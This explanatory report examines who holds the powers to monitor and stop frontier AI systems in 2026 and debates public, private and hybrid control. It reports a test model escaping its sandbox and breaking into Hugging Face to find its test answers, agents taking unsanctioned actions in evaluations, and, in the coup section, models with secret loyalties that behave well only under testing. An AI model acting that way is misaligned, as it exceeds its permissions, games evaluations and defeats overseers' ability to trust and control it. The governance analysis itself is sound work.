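# Assessing and Separating the Powers to Monitor and Stop AI Systems

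## What monitoring and intervention consist of, and who holds them now

Oversight of advanced AI systems depends on two powers, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means gathering and interpreting evidence of what an AI system and its developer are doing, and it includes access to models, logs, staff and incidents. Intervention means changing what a system or developer may do, by delaying, restricting, correcting, halting or withdrawing a system. In late 2026, companies, government agencies and outside testers share these powers unequally, and writers on AI governance disagree about how to divide them safely.

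People disagree about whether the danger lies mainly in who holds the powers to monitor and stop AI systems or in how concentrated those powers are. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing escaped from its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, to look for the answers to its test, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Because OpenAI was running the test, its own staff held both the records and the power to stop it. Someone who distrusts companies in this role will want a public body to hold both. Someone who distrusts any single overseer will want to divide them between different organisations, public or private. Someone who cares most about speed may want one body to hold both, so that nobody has to pass on a warning before the test can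 be stopped.

### Terms

Stop power, the strongest form of intervention, is the authority and practical ability to halt training, deployment or a running agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). The controller is the organisation that decides how to build and use a powerful AI system. A private controller is a company, a public controller is a state body, and in a hybrid arrangement both hold decision rights. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

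Concentration of functions is the degree to which few actors hold the power to monitor or to intervene, or one actor holds both powers. Either can occur without the other. A single agency might do all the monitoring in a country but have no power to intervene. Ten companies might each monitor and stop only their own models. Separation of functions means giving monitoring, judgement, intervention and review to bodies that do not depend on one another.

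Formal separation is weak evidence of effective independence. Effective independence is a body's ability to reach and act on its own findings, given who funds it, appoints it and grants it access. An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI systems or audits their developers, and it may have high or low effective independence. A monitor or regulator is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees or of whoever appoints it, so a public agency with no ties to industry can still be captured by the minister who appoints it.

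### The five steps of oversight

Oversight of a model or an incident runs through five steps:

1. Observe: test the model, read its logs, question staff, collect reports of incidents.
2. Judge: decide, against some standard, whether the evidence shows a risk that calls for action.
3. Order: issue a decision that binds the developer, such as a delay or a recall.
4. Carry out: end the training run, close off access or shut down the agent.
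5. Review: check afterwards whether the judgement and the order were sound, and correct them if they were not.

Ordering and carrying out together make up intervention, and stop power requires both.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how different bodies can hold different steps. As the developer, OpenAI observed the model first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the company had also submitted Astra to the US government for review, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. That review is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

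The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, does part of the judging by deciding how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". That decision determines only whether a model belongs in the scheme. The order gives nobody the power to decide whether a model is fit for release, and section 3(c) rules out reading the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Under this scheme, OpenAI kept the power to decide on Astra's release and to carry out that decision. Review is the weakest step because outsiders have almost nothing to check. The framework is confidential, and CBS News notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose that a review took place.

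### Evidence, authority and ability

A body that can detect a danger may not have the right to act on it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action. The Institute could publish an account of these events but could not compel any company to change a model.

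Legal authority over an AI system is different from the practical ability to control it. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the US Commerce Department in June 2026 barred Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from giving foreigners access to two of its models without a licence. The company could not single out foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Only Anthropic could operate the controls, and the shutdown went further than the order's wording.

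Understaffing creates a similar gap. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, gained legal power over frontier models in August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Who holds what in late 2026

Developers hold the fullest set of powers. A company that trains a frontier model has the model, the logs and the staff who built it, and it can decide on its own to pause a training run or withdraw a product. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. However, each developer can monitor only its own systems.

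Independent evaluators see what developers let them see, and they have no power to order anything. Hatheway describes how METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities of frontier models, gets access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with. She still considers it useful because it publishes its findings. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes what people in the field have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and she has bills on the subject, but the contracts behind it are not in dispute. California has since passed a law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators.

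A cloud company that rents out the machines for a training run can in practice stop the run by closing the customer's account. It ordinarily sees how much computing the customer uses but very little of what the model is doing. A chip maker can refuse a sale but has little control over chips it has already delivered. Contracts set most of these limits, although states can add their own. According to Mondaq, the cloud industry is unsure of its duties because the Commerce Department claims that giving someone access to a model counts as an export.

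In the United States, three bodies divide the federal share of monitoring and intervention. One is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) and cannot block a release. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Kornbluh, a critic of the administration's approach, compares that sum with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration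 spends on overseeing drugs.

Who the centre reports to is also changing. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story in which two former officials said the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House and adds that two White House officials had already been invited to co-manage the centre. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they agree that the centre is moving closer to the White House. Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and money.

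The NSA makes the threshold decision under the June order, using classified tests. The Commerce Department itself holds the strongest federal lever, its power over exports. It can send a single company a letter requiring a licence for particular exports. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the June letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule about items that foreign military intelligence might use. Mondaq describes applying these laws to an AI model as novel. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Several bills pending in Congress would give federal oversight a firmer legal basis.

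The UK AI Security Institute has more money than CAISI but also lacks authority. It has no statutory mandate, and it tests the models that companies choose to submit.

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers of these public bodies. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes this statement as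 new in connection with specific incidents.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider for documents and information, and it can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Accounts differ on whether the Commission can do this before a model is released. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that it can, whereas Schwab and colleagues class Articles 91 to 93 as supervision after a model has reached the market.

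The Commission began by sending formal requests for information in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives it as the 29th. One set covered safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

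The AI Office can also get evidence from insiders, who can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and from companies that build products on someone else's model, which can lodge complaints about its provider. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. A company can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts, so a body outside the Commission holds the review step.

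| Holder | Evidence within reach | What it can order or stop | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own models, logs and staff | Their own training, deployment and agents | No view of other companies' systems |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever developers grant, sometimes before release | Nothing | Dependence on developers for contracts and access |
| Cloud and chip providers | Customers' use of computing, little of model behaviour | Computing accounts and future chip sales | Contracts; little hold over chips already sold |
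| CAISI | Models from five developers, by voluntary agreement | Nothing | $10 million a year, no permanent leader |
| NSA | Classified tests of cyber capability | Designation of "covered frontier models", without power to block release | Voluntary participation by developers |
| US Commerce Department | CAISI's work and contacts with companies | Exports of models and foreign access to them, by licence | Untested legal basis; companies must carry out its orders |
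| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies choose to submit | Nothing | No statutory mandate |
| European Commission | Documents, its own evaluations, whistleblowers and complaints | Corrective steps, restriction, withdrawal, recall and fines | Evaluation unit of 36; own test environments unfinished |

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have to oversee models built by companies in other countries. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty such "AI middle powers", including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union, which they counted as one. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's primary legal texts for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and serious incident reporting.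 When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. The dataset contains 101 legal and policy instruments, 382 provisions and 144 public bodies.

No named safety or evaluation institute in the sample has enforcement powers. These institutes are those of the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France. The European AI Office is the only evaluating body that can act on what it finds. Of the 144 bodies in the sample, 48 percent have enforcement powers, but most of those are ministries and regulators that existed before the AI question arose. Only four of the 31 bodies that governments designed specifically for AI have enforcement powers, and one of them, in Kenya, has only been proposed in a bill.

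The rules follow the same pattern. Only 22 percent of provisions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party; some do both. Six of the 136 are binding, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The paper's abstract omits South Korea, stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to carry out evaluations.) Tests of whether anyone can stop or override a system appear four times in the sample, three of them in one framework from New South Wales. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require the assessor to share the result with a named authority, and no instrument creates a body to read incident reports from different companies together.

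The study is a working paper. It leaves out the United States, China, defence and national security, and Schwab and colleagues chose the sample deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the world at large. They also based their categories partly on EU law, which favours the EU in any comparison of coverage. Most importantly, they coded the powers that each body has on paper, and practice can be very different. Japan, for example, has no binding law on general-purpose AI, yet an expert there told them that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey".

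## The view that the identity of the controller matters most

Many people who write about AI governance think outcomes depend mostly on the character of whoever controls the AI systems. They ask whether a company, a government or a partnership between them would have the best motives and the strongest claim to decide on everyone's behalf. If the right organisation is in charge, they worry less about how much power it holds.

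The question of who should control AI reached mainstream politics in 2026. By June, Senator Bernie Sanders had argued that the US government should own half of large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about federal shareholdings, according to Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). In September, Italy's Five Star Movement added "state-run artificial intelligence" to its programme, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it.

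Opponents of public ownership do not always trust companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said "I hope not" when an interviewer asked whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, although the administration had already taken 10 percent of the chip maker Intel. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that he also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have become more open to government intervention because they want protection from lawsuits and financial trouble. The heads of both companies have asked for federal rules, but Il Foglio points out that neither has mentioned nationalisation.

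The most detailed proposals concern future artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought, a research organisation, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts.

### Public control

The most ambitious argument for public control starts from the possibility that the first organisation to build AGI would end up governing the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes this argument on the assumption that developers can make an AGI reliably pursue the goals they give it. The first project to build one would have to choose those goals, and by default its governing board would make the final decision wherever the written goals are unclear or need changing. The board would therefore control the AGI and any systems the AGI builds.

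Suppose also that AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, soon follows. Unless others acted quickly, the project could then gain a large enough lead to dominate every other power. Forethought imagines the project automating more than 99 percent of the economy, raising an army and disarming its rivals without bloodshed. The project's internal rules would then become the constitution of a world government, even if nobody had written them for that purpose.

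Forethought argues that this prospect makes a government-led project more attractive than a private one. Corporate governance is not designed to restrain political power and is untested in that role. If a company's AGI obeyed the chief executive, the result would probably be autocracy. If it obeyed the board, the chief executive might still outwit the directors, collude with them or ignore them once the AGI worked. Even a board that kept control would represent the largest shareholders, who are probably a small part of society. Democratic governments have more legitimacy and more experience of restraining rulers. Forethought also expects a government to take over a successful private project anyway, hastily and without involving other countries, so it prefers to plan for public control in advance.

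Forethought uses "public control" to mean control by a coalition of democracies. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. A project open to every country would represent more people, but Forethought doubts that the United States would accept one and thinks the gain would be modest. Going from a single ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it by about ten. This calculation treats every citizen of a member state as having a say, which favors the coalition.

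A companion piece, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns the idea into a draft treaty based on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that built a global satellite network. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would do the technical work under contract. Members would have to replace the arrangement within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

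Only countries could vote, and their votes would be proportional to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. The treaty would reserve 10 percent for countries that had agreed to stop training frontier models, and other countries and investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Changing the AI's fundamental goals, deploying a system or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore block such a decision. The United States could also block it alone, because it would hold more than a third of the votes.

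The treaty would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could reassemble them without two-thirds of the founders. Forethought proposes these measures because the United States might otherwise seize the data centres once AGI was working.

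Forethought thinks that a public monopoly would face less pressure to race than competing companies and could protect its models better from theft, but that it might also abuse its power and innovate less. Of the feasible options, Forethought prefers the international project, though it is not confident that this would be better than well-regulated private development. Both of its papers are unfinished, and their author does not plan to continue the research. The argument about world government also depends on a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. People who accept that premise can still doubt that every government would be a suitable controller. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a project under direct US government control, warns that a careless or insecure one might harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

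### Private control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends company ownership partly on grounds of fairness. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies should develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in them. The host government would write the safety rules. Bostrom thinks the present arrangement already resembles this model, so he is largely arguing against moving away from it.

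His main example is an American company called AGI Corp. It might issue Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B or C shares. Founders and other key parties could receive Class C shares. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could invest up to perhaps 20 percent per country.

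The US government would keep strong powers to intervene. It could forbid a product, vet technical staff or shut down work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom expects investors in many countries to defend these promises because they would have money at stake. He also hopes rivals who could share in the profits and votes would feel less need to race or sabotage the project.

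Bostrom questions whether a national project would be more representative than a company. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's people, so an American public project would exclude the other 95.8 percent from ownership and influence. He also compares the two by their Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has an equal share, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and calculates 0.96 for an American project in which every citizen had an equal stake and no foreigner had any.

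The calculation is sound, but it measures shares of wealth better than it measures power over an AI system. Founders with a thousand votes per share could control AGI Corp even if millions of people owned a little of it. Bostrom acknowledges that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, already control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. He also makes the comparison with a purely American project, whereas Forethought's coalition would exclude fewer people and set aside equity for countries outside it.

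A more general defence of private control is that critics compare real companies with imaginary governments. *Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) takes this point from the economist Harold Demsetz, who called this mistake the "grass is always greener" fallacy. Evidence that companies seek profit and handle AI risks badly does not show that a government would handle them better. Officials may lack technical expertise, struggle to gather information and react too slowly. Anyone who proposes licences or audits should therefore explain why officials would run them better than companies would.

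Zhang is right about the burden of proof, but it applies to both sides. He notes that companies regulate themselves well especially when users can see the improvement and want it. That condition holds for a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but not for a model that thieves might steal or one that behaves well only during tests, since customers would see nothing wrong until the harm happened.

Thierer's objection concerns innovation. He describes markets as a process of discovery in which rival firms try different ideas and customers choose among them. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to pursue. Thierer applies this objection to both full nationalisation and government shareholdings, and prefers general regulation and broad taxes. Much of his case is for having many developers, which a private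 monopoly such as AGI Corp in Bostrom's example would not provide. Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several.

Critics of private control answer that companies lack a public mandate. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how AI chief executives write about AGI, argues that these executives' essays make AGI seem inevitable and present their firms as indispensable. A state that sets the direction of a technology should answer to the public whose future it shapes. Companies have duties to their investors, and OpenAI's governance has proved fragile under commercial pressure.

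Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI capabilities rose quickly. Officials would then have to work closely with the AI company, perhaps through a dedicated task force, government representatives inside the firm or a permanent oversight board. He argues that the faster events move, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the individuals in key posts. This is a good reason to care who is in charge, although it concerns particular people more than types of organisation.

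### Hybrid control

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a partnership between governments and companies that the United States would lead with democratic allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth. Companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would take part. The partners would start with a pilot training run, expand the project if the run went well, and eventually merge the remaining private and national projects into it.

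His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor and allied countries share the costs in return for different levels of access. He prefers this comparison to the more common one with CERN, the European physics laboratory, because frontier AI has far more military importance than particle physics. The F-35 programme is also a warning, because it is notorious for delays and overspending.

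Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding adversarial races, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. He reasons that companies face pressure from investors and competitors, while a national project could undermine democracy at home and provoke rivals abroad. In an allied project, several governments would have to share evidence and persuade one another, which makes a reckless decision by one leader less likely. The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

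Belfield's proposed partnership would share less power than its name suggests. He thinks that voting would risk deadlock or leave the US government outvoted, so he expects the United States to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. They could object and, ultimately, leave. Their departure would hurt the project, because allies control essential parts of the chip supply chain, but Belfield admits that a rival project without the United States would struggle. The East Asian allies also depend on American military protection. Forethought's draft treaty would give allies more formal power, since four founders could block a major decision.

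Belfield also thinks outright nationalisation is unlikely, because buying the leading companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. A partnership would keep the companies' money in the project and their staff working on it willingly.

Bostrom's model is also partly hybrid. He argues that open global investment would create "a kind of dual veto", because the company and the host government would both hold significant power. Either could stop a new system from going ahead, whereas in a nationalised project the government alone would decide.

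Two vetoes protect the public only if their holders sometimes disagree. A company that wants to beat its competitors and a government that wants to beat China may both approve the same dangerous system. The company's veto also lasts only as long as the government respects it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that the US Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts, might produce much the same result as nationalisation without a change of ownership.

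Bostrom suggests making the company harder to seize by placing some of its data centres abroad and giving other countries a way to switch them off. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key and send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. Several countries would have to act together to halt them. Bostrom means this to protect investors, but it would also let foreign governments jointly shut down some of an American company's data centres.

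### The three compared

The table compares the three kinds of controller as their advocates and critics describe them.

| | Public | Private | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Security, national advantage and re-election; little pressure to make a profit | Profit and market share; some scope to put a public mission first | A mixture of both, which may restrain each partner or push both the same way |
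| Answerability | To voters, legislatures and courts, though secrecy can weaken all three | To investors and directors, and to regulators where the law provides | To several bodies, with a risk that each partner blames the other |
| Coercive force | Commands armies and police | Has none of its own and must obey a state that does | The state partner has it and could use it against the company |
| Expertise | Mostly hired or contracted from companies | Strongest, because companies employ the people who build frontier models | Draws on the companies' staff |
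| Security | Strongest, with vetting and help from intelligence agencies | Weakest without state help | Between the two, because more partners means more places to steal from |
| Removing a bad leader | Elections, impeachment or courts, if they still work | Directors or shareholders, unless the leader holds most of the votes; the state as a last resort | Each partner removes its own leader; allies and companies can withdraw |

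Companies have the advantage in expertise, and states have it in force and security. Which of them has better incentives and is more answerable depends on how well the particular government or company works. Public control will look better if an accountable government is compared with a company dominated by its founder, and private control will if a secretive government is compared with a well-regulated company.

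### Providers and deployers

A narrower version of the dispute concerns the provider, the company that builds a model, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or a hospital. One of them must have the final say when an AI agent is about to do something important.

The case for the provider as controller is that it knows the model best. It can detect a dangerous capability before any customer can, and it can withhold the model from everyone at once. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) finds this reasoning in the writings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and in the company's safety policy, under which its executives review risk reports before making deployment decisions.

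Wang argues that deployers should nevertheless decide on particular actions. When an agent at a law firm is about to send documents to an outside expert, the provider may see only an ordinary file transfer. The firm knows whether it has approved the recipient, whether the account is personal or corporate and how sensitive the case is. Similar problems arise when an agent changes a payment system or grants an employee special access. The deployer also has to explain the result to customers, auditors and regulators.

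Wang scores both arrangements on six criteria, and the provider does better on only one, the ability to see dangers in the model itself. He favours the deployer on the other five, which include knowledge of local circumstances, responsibility for consequences and avoiding concentration. He also reads public guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that none of it gives providers exclusive authority. The EU's rules lean most towards providers, while guidance from Singapore and the US standards agency NIST leans strongly towards deployers.

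This evidence is weaker than it looks. Much of the guidance is voluntary advice for organisations that use AI, so it naturally discusses their responsibilities. Wang works for a company and acknowledges that his closeness to one system for recording and approving agents' actions may bias him towards deployers.

Wang accepts a large exception, because deployers may govern unevenly and cannot see flaws that only specialised tests reveal. He would let providers and other upstream authorities decide whether to release a model or give it dangerous tools, while deployers decide whether a particular action may go ahead. If an action raises both kinds of risk, he would require approval from both the upstream authority and the deployer.

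The division is sensible, but Wang's principle that authority should follow consequences leaves out people who are neither providers nor deployers. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was both provider and deployer, but the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no authority over the test. Giving deployers the final say would not protect such outsiders unless someone else could also intervene.

### What ownership changes and what checks change

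Two public projects can differ more than either differs from a company. The US government ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, with little outside scrutiny. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Forethought's coalition would also be public, but foreign governments would vote on its major decisions and have access to its kill switches. Companies vary just as much. A founder who holds most of the votes can ignore small shareholders, while a board can fire a chief executive who doesn't hold them.

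Much of the case for particular owners therefore depends on the checks they would face. Belfield ranks the allied project first for resistance to misuse mainly because several governments and companies would watch it. Forethought wants public control but adds voting rules and split weights because it does not trust the United States to hold AGI alone. Bostrom wants private ownership but relies on a government that can shut down development.

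Security also depends less on ownership than the table might suggest. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and that companies would need state help to reach the highest levels. For example, American employers cannot turn away non-citizens unless the government requires them to. These limits are a reason for the state to impose security rules and help companies meet them, as it already does in the defence industry. Companies such as Lockheed Martin build most advanced American weapons, and the government vets their staff, places its own employees in their facilities and controls what they share with foreigners, usually without owning any of their shares.

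Transferring ownership to the state would not transfer expertise either, at least at first. Forethought's public project would hire AI companies to do the work, and Belfield's partnership is largely meant to keep the companies' staff willing to do it.

Ownership matters more for incentives. Investors expect a return, and directors who delay a product have to justify the cost to them. A government can pause a project without losing customers. But governments also race, as Belfield argues in his criticism of national projects. A company can also become a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more freedom to put a public mission ahead of profit. Ownership therefore changes the reasons to hurry but doesn't remove them. It also changes whose interests count, since foreigners can buy shares in a listed company but cannot vote in American elections.

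People who think the controller's identity matters most can reply that, under any reform, only states would command armies and police. A company can refuse to sell its model to a rival, but it cannot force the rival to stop building one. A state can force the rival to stop, and it can also compel the company. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have taken authority over the national security uses of every technology that materially changed the balance of state power. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. They also classified cryptography as a munition and demanded access to the keys, although private companies had developed it commercially.

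These cases only partly support the reply. Strong cryptography spread into ordinary commerce despite the controls, so authority over military uses did not bring control of the whole technology. Coercive force also lets a state intervene without owning anything, as the US Commerce Department did with its June letter to Anthropic.

The state's greater force is also a problem for advocates of public ownership. Forethought considers a private company less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the state has far more force and can monitor the company and take it over. If the state owns the project, no stronger domestic power can restrain it, and other countries would have to rely on threats of war or restrictions on chip-making equipment. Forethought therefore looks to a coalition for safety.

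The state could protect against a private AGI project only while it remained stronger than the company running it. If the company's AGI could build an army quickly, as Forethought thinks possible after an intelligence explosion, the government would have to notice the danger and act before the company could resist. A public project could remove a different check on its leaders, because soldiers and police can refuse an unlawful order and their automated replacements might not. In either case, who was in charge would matter most once nobody else could remove them.

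## The view that concentration matters more than identity

The opposing view is that no company or government is trustworthy enough to hold every power over AI, so it matters more how many independent parties share those powers than who they are. James Madison applied the same idea to government in *The Federalist 47* (1788), where he called the accumulation of all legislative, executive and judicial powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". He applied this to rulers of every kind, "whether of one, a few or many, and whether hereditary, self appointed, or elective".

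Madison accepted some overlap between the three branches of government. He was defending the proposed US Constitution against critics who complained that it mixed the branches, and who relied on the French philosopher Montesquieu. Montesquieu had taken Britain as his model of a free constitution. Madison pointed out that the British king could veto laws and appointed the judges, while one house of Parliament was the highest court of appeal. He concluded that Montesquieu allowed one branch some influence over another, and objected only to anyone who held the whole power of one branch also holding the whole power of another.

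Applied to AI, Madison's test would allow an evaluator to delay a model's release for a month, even though this would give a monitor some power to intervene. It would rule out giving one body sole control over both gathering evidence about every model and deciding how to respond. A frontier developer is close to having that control over its own systems. The European Commission is further from it because companies carry out its orders and courts can overturn them.

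Madison was writing about branches of government, which rule over everybody. A company that monitors and stops only its own chatbot does not rule over anyone, so his argument applies to AI companies only if control of an AI system can become power over other people.

### How AI could remove existing checks

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how that could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, a handful of people might take power without anyone else's cooperation. The paper describes three ways this might happen.

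A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey him alone. A head of state might fill the army with autonomous weapons and the civil service with AI officials that follow all his orders, even unlawful ones. A chief executive could do the same in a company until no employee was left who might refuse an instruction or warn the board.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Someone with enough control over training could build a model that behaves normally in tests but serves that person when it gets the chance. Company leaders are in the best position to do this. A head of state would need either accomplices at the developer or a government project that trained its own models. If the army and the police bought such a model, they would also get its secret loyalty, and a model that helped to train its successors could pass the loyalty on.

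Finally, a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. AI that is very good at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or hacking would be useful in a coup, especially if nobody else had comparable systems to defend themselves with. Executives could postpone a release while running many copies of the model internally. A head of state could classify a model and restrict it to a loyal agency.

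Each mechanism could serve either kind of leader, which supports the view that concentration is the main danger. Replacing an untrustworthy chief executive with a minister would leave all three mechanisms available. Davidson and his co-authors mostly recommend countermeasures that divide control. Their recommendations include outside audits for secret loyalties, rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, and giving several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities.

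The identity of the leader still affects how a coup would begin. A president already commands an army and needs only to automate it, whereas a chief executive first has to get the company's models into the armed forces. Monitors would therefore have to watch military orders in the first case and model training and sales in the second. The whole argument also depends on AI systems that could replace most soldiers and officials, which nobody has built yet.

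### One Western AGI project or several

Merging all Western AGI development into a single project would be an extreme case of concentration. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, compares how a single project and several competing ones would affect racing, power and security.

A merger would end the race that gives Western companies a reason to neglect safety. Forethought thinks the benefit might be modest, because teams within the project could still compete and governments could slow separate companies by regulating them. Competition also helps safety, because companies examine their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products when customers can tell the difference.

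A single project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. If the United States combined all Western computing power, it might gain a longer lead, which would give it time to pause before building superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. A single project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. If its supporters had justified it as a way to beat China, politicians would find it harder to pause even with a comfortable lead.

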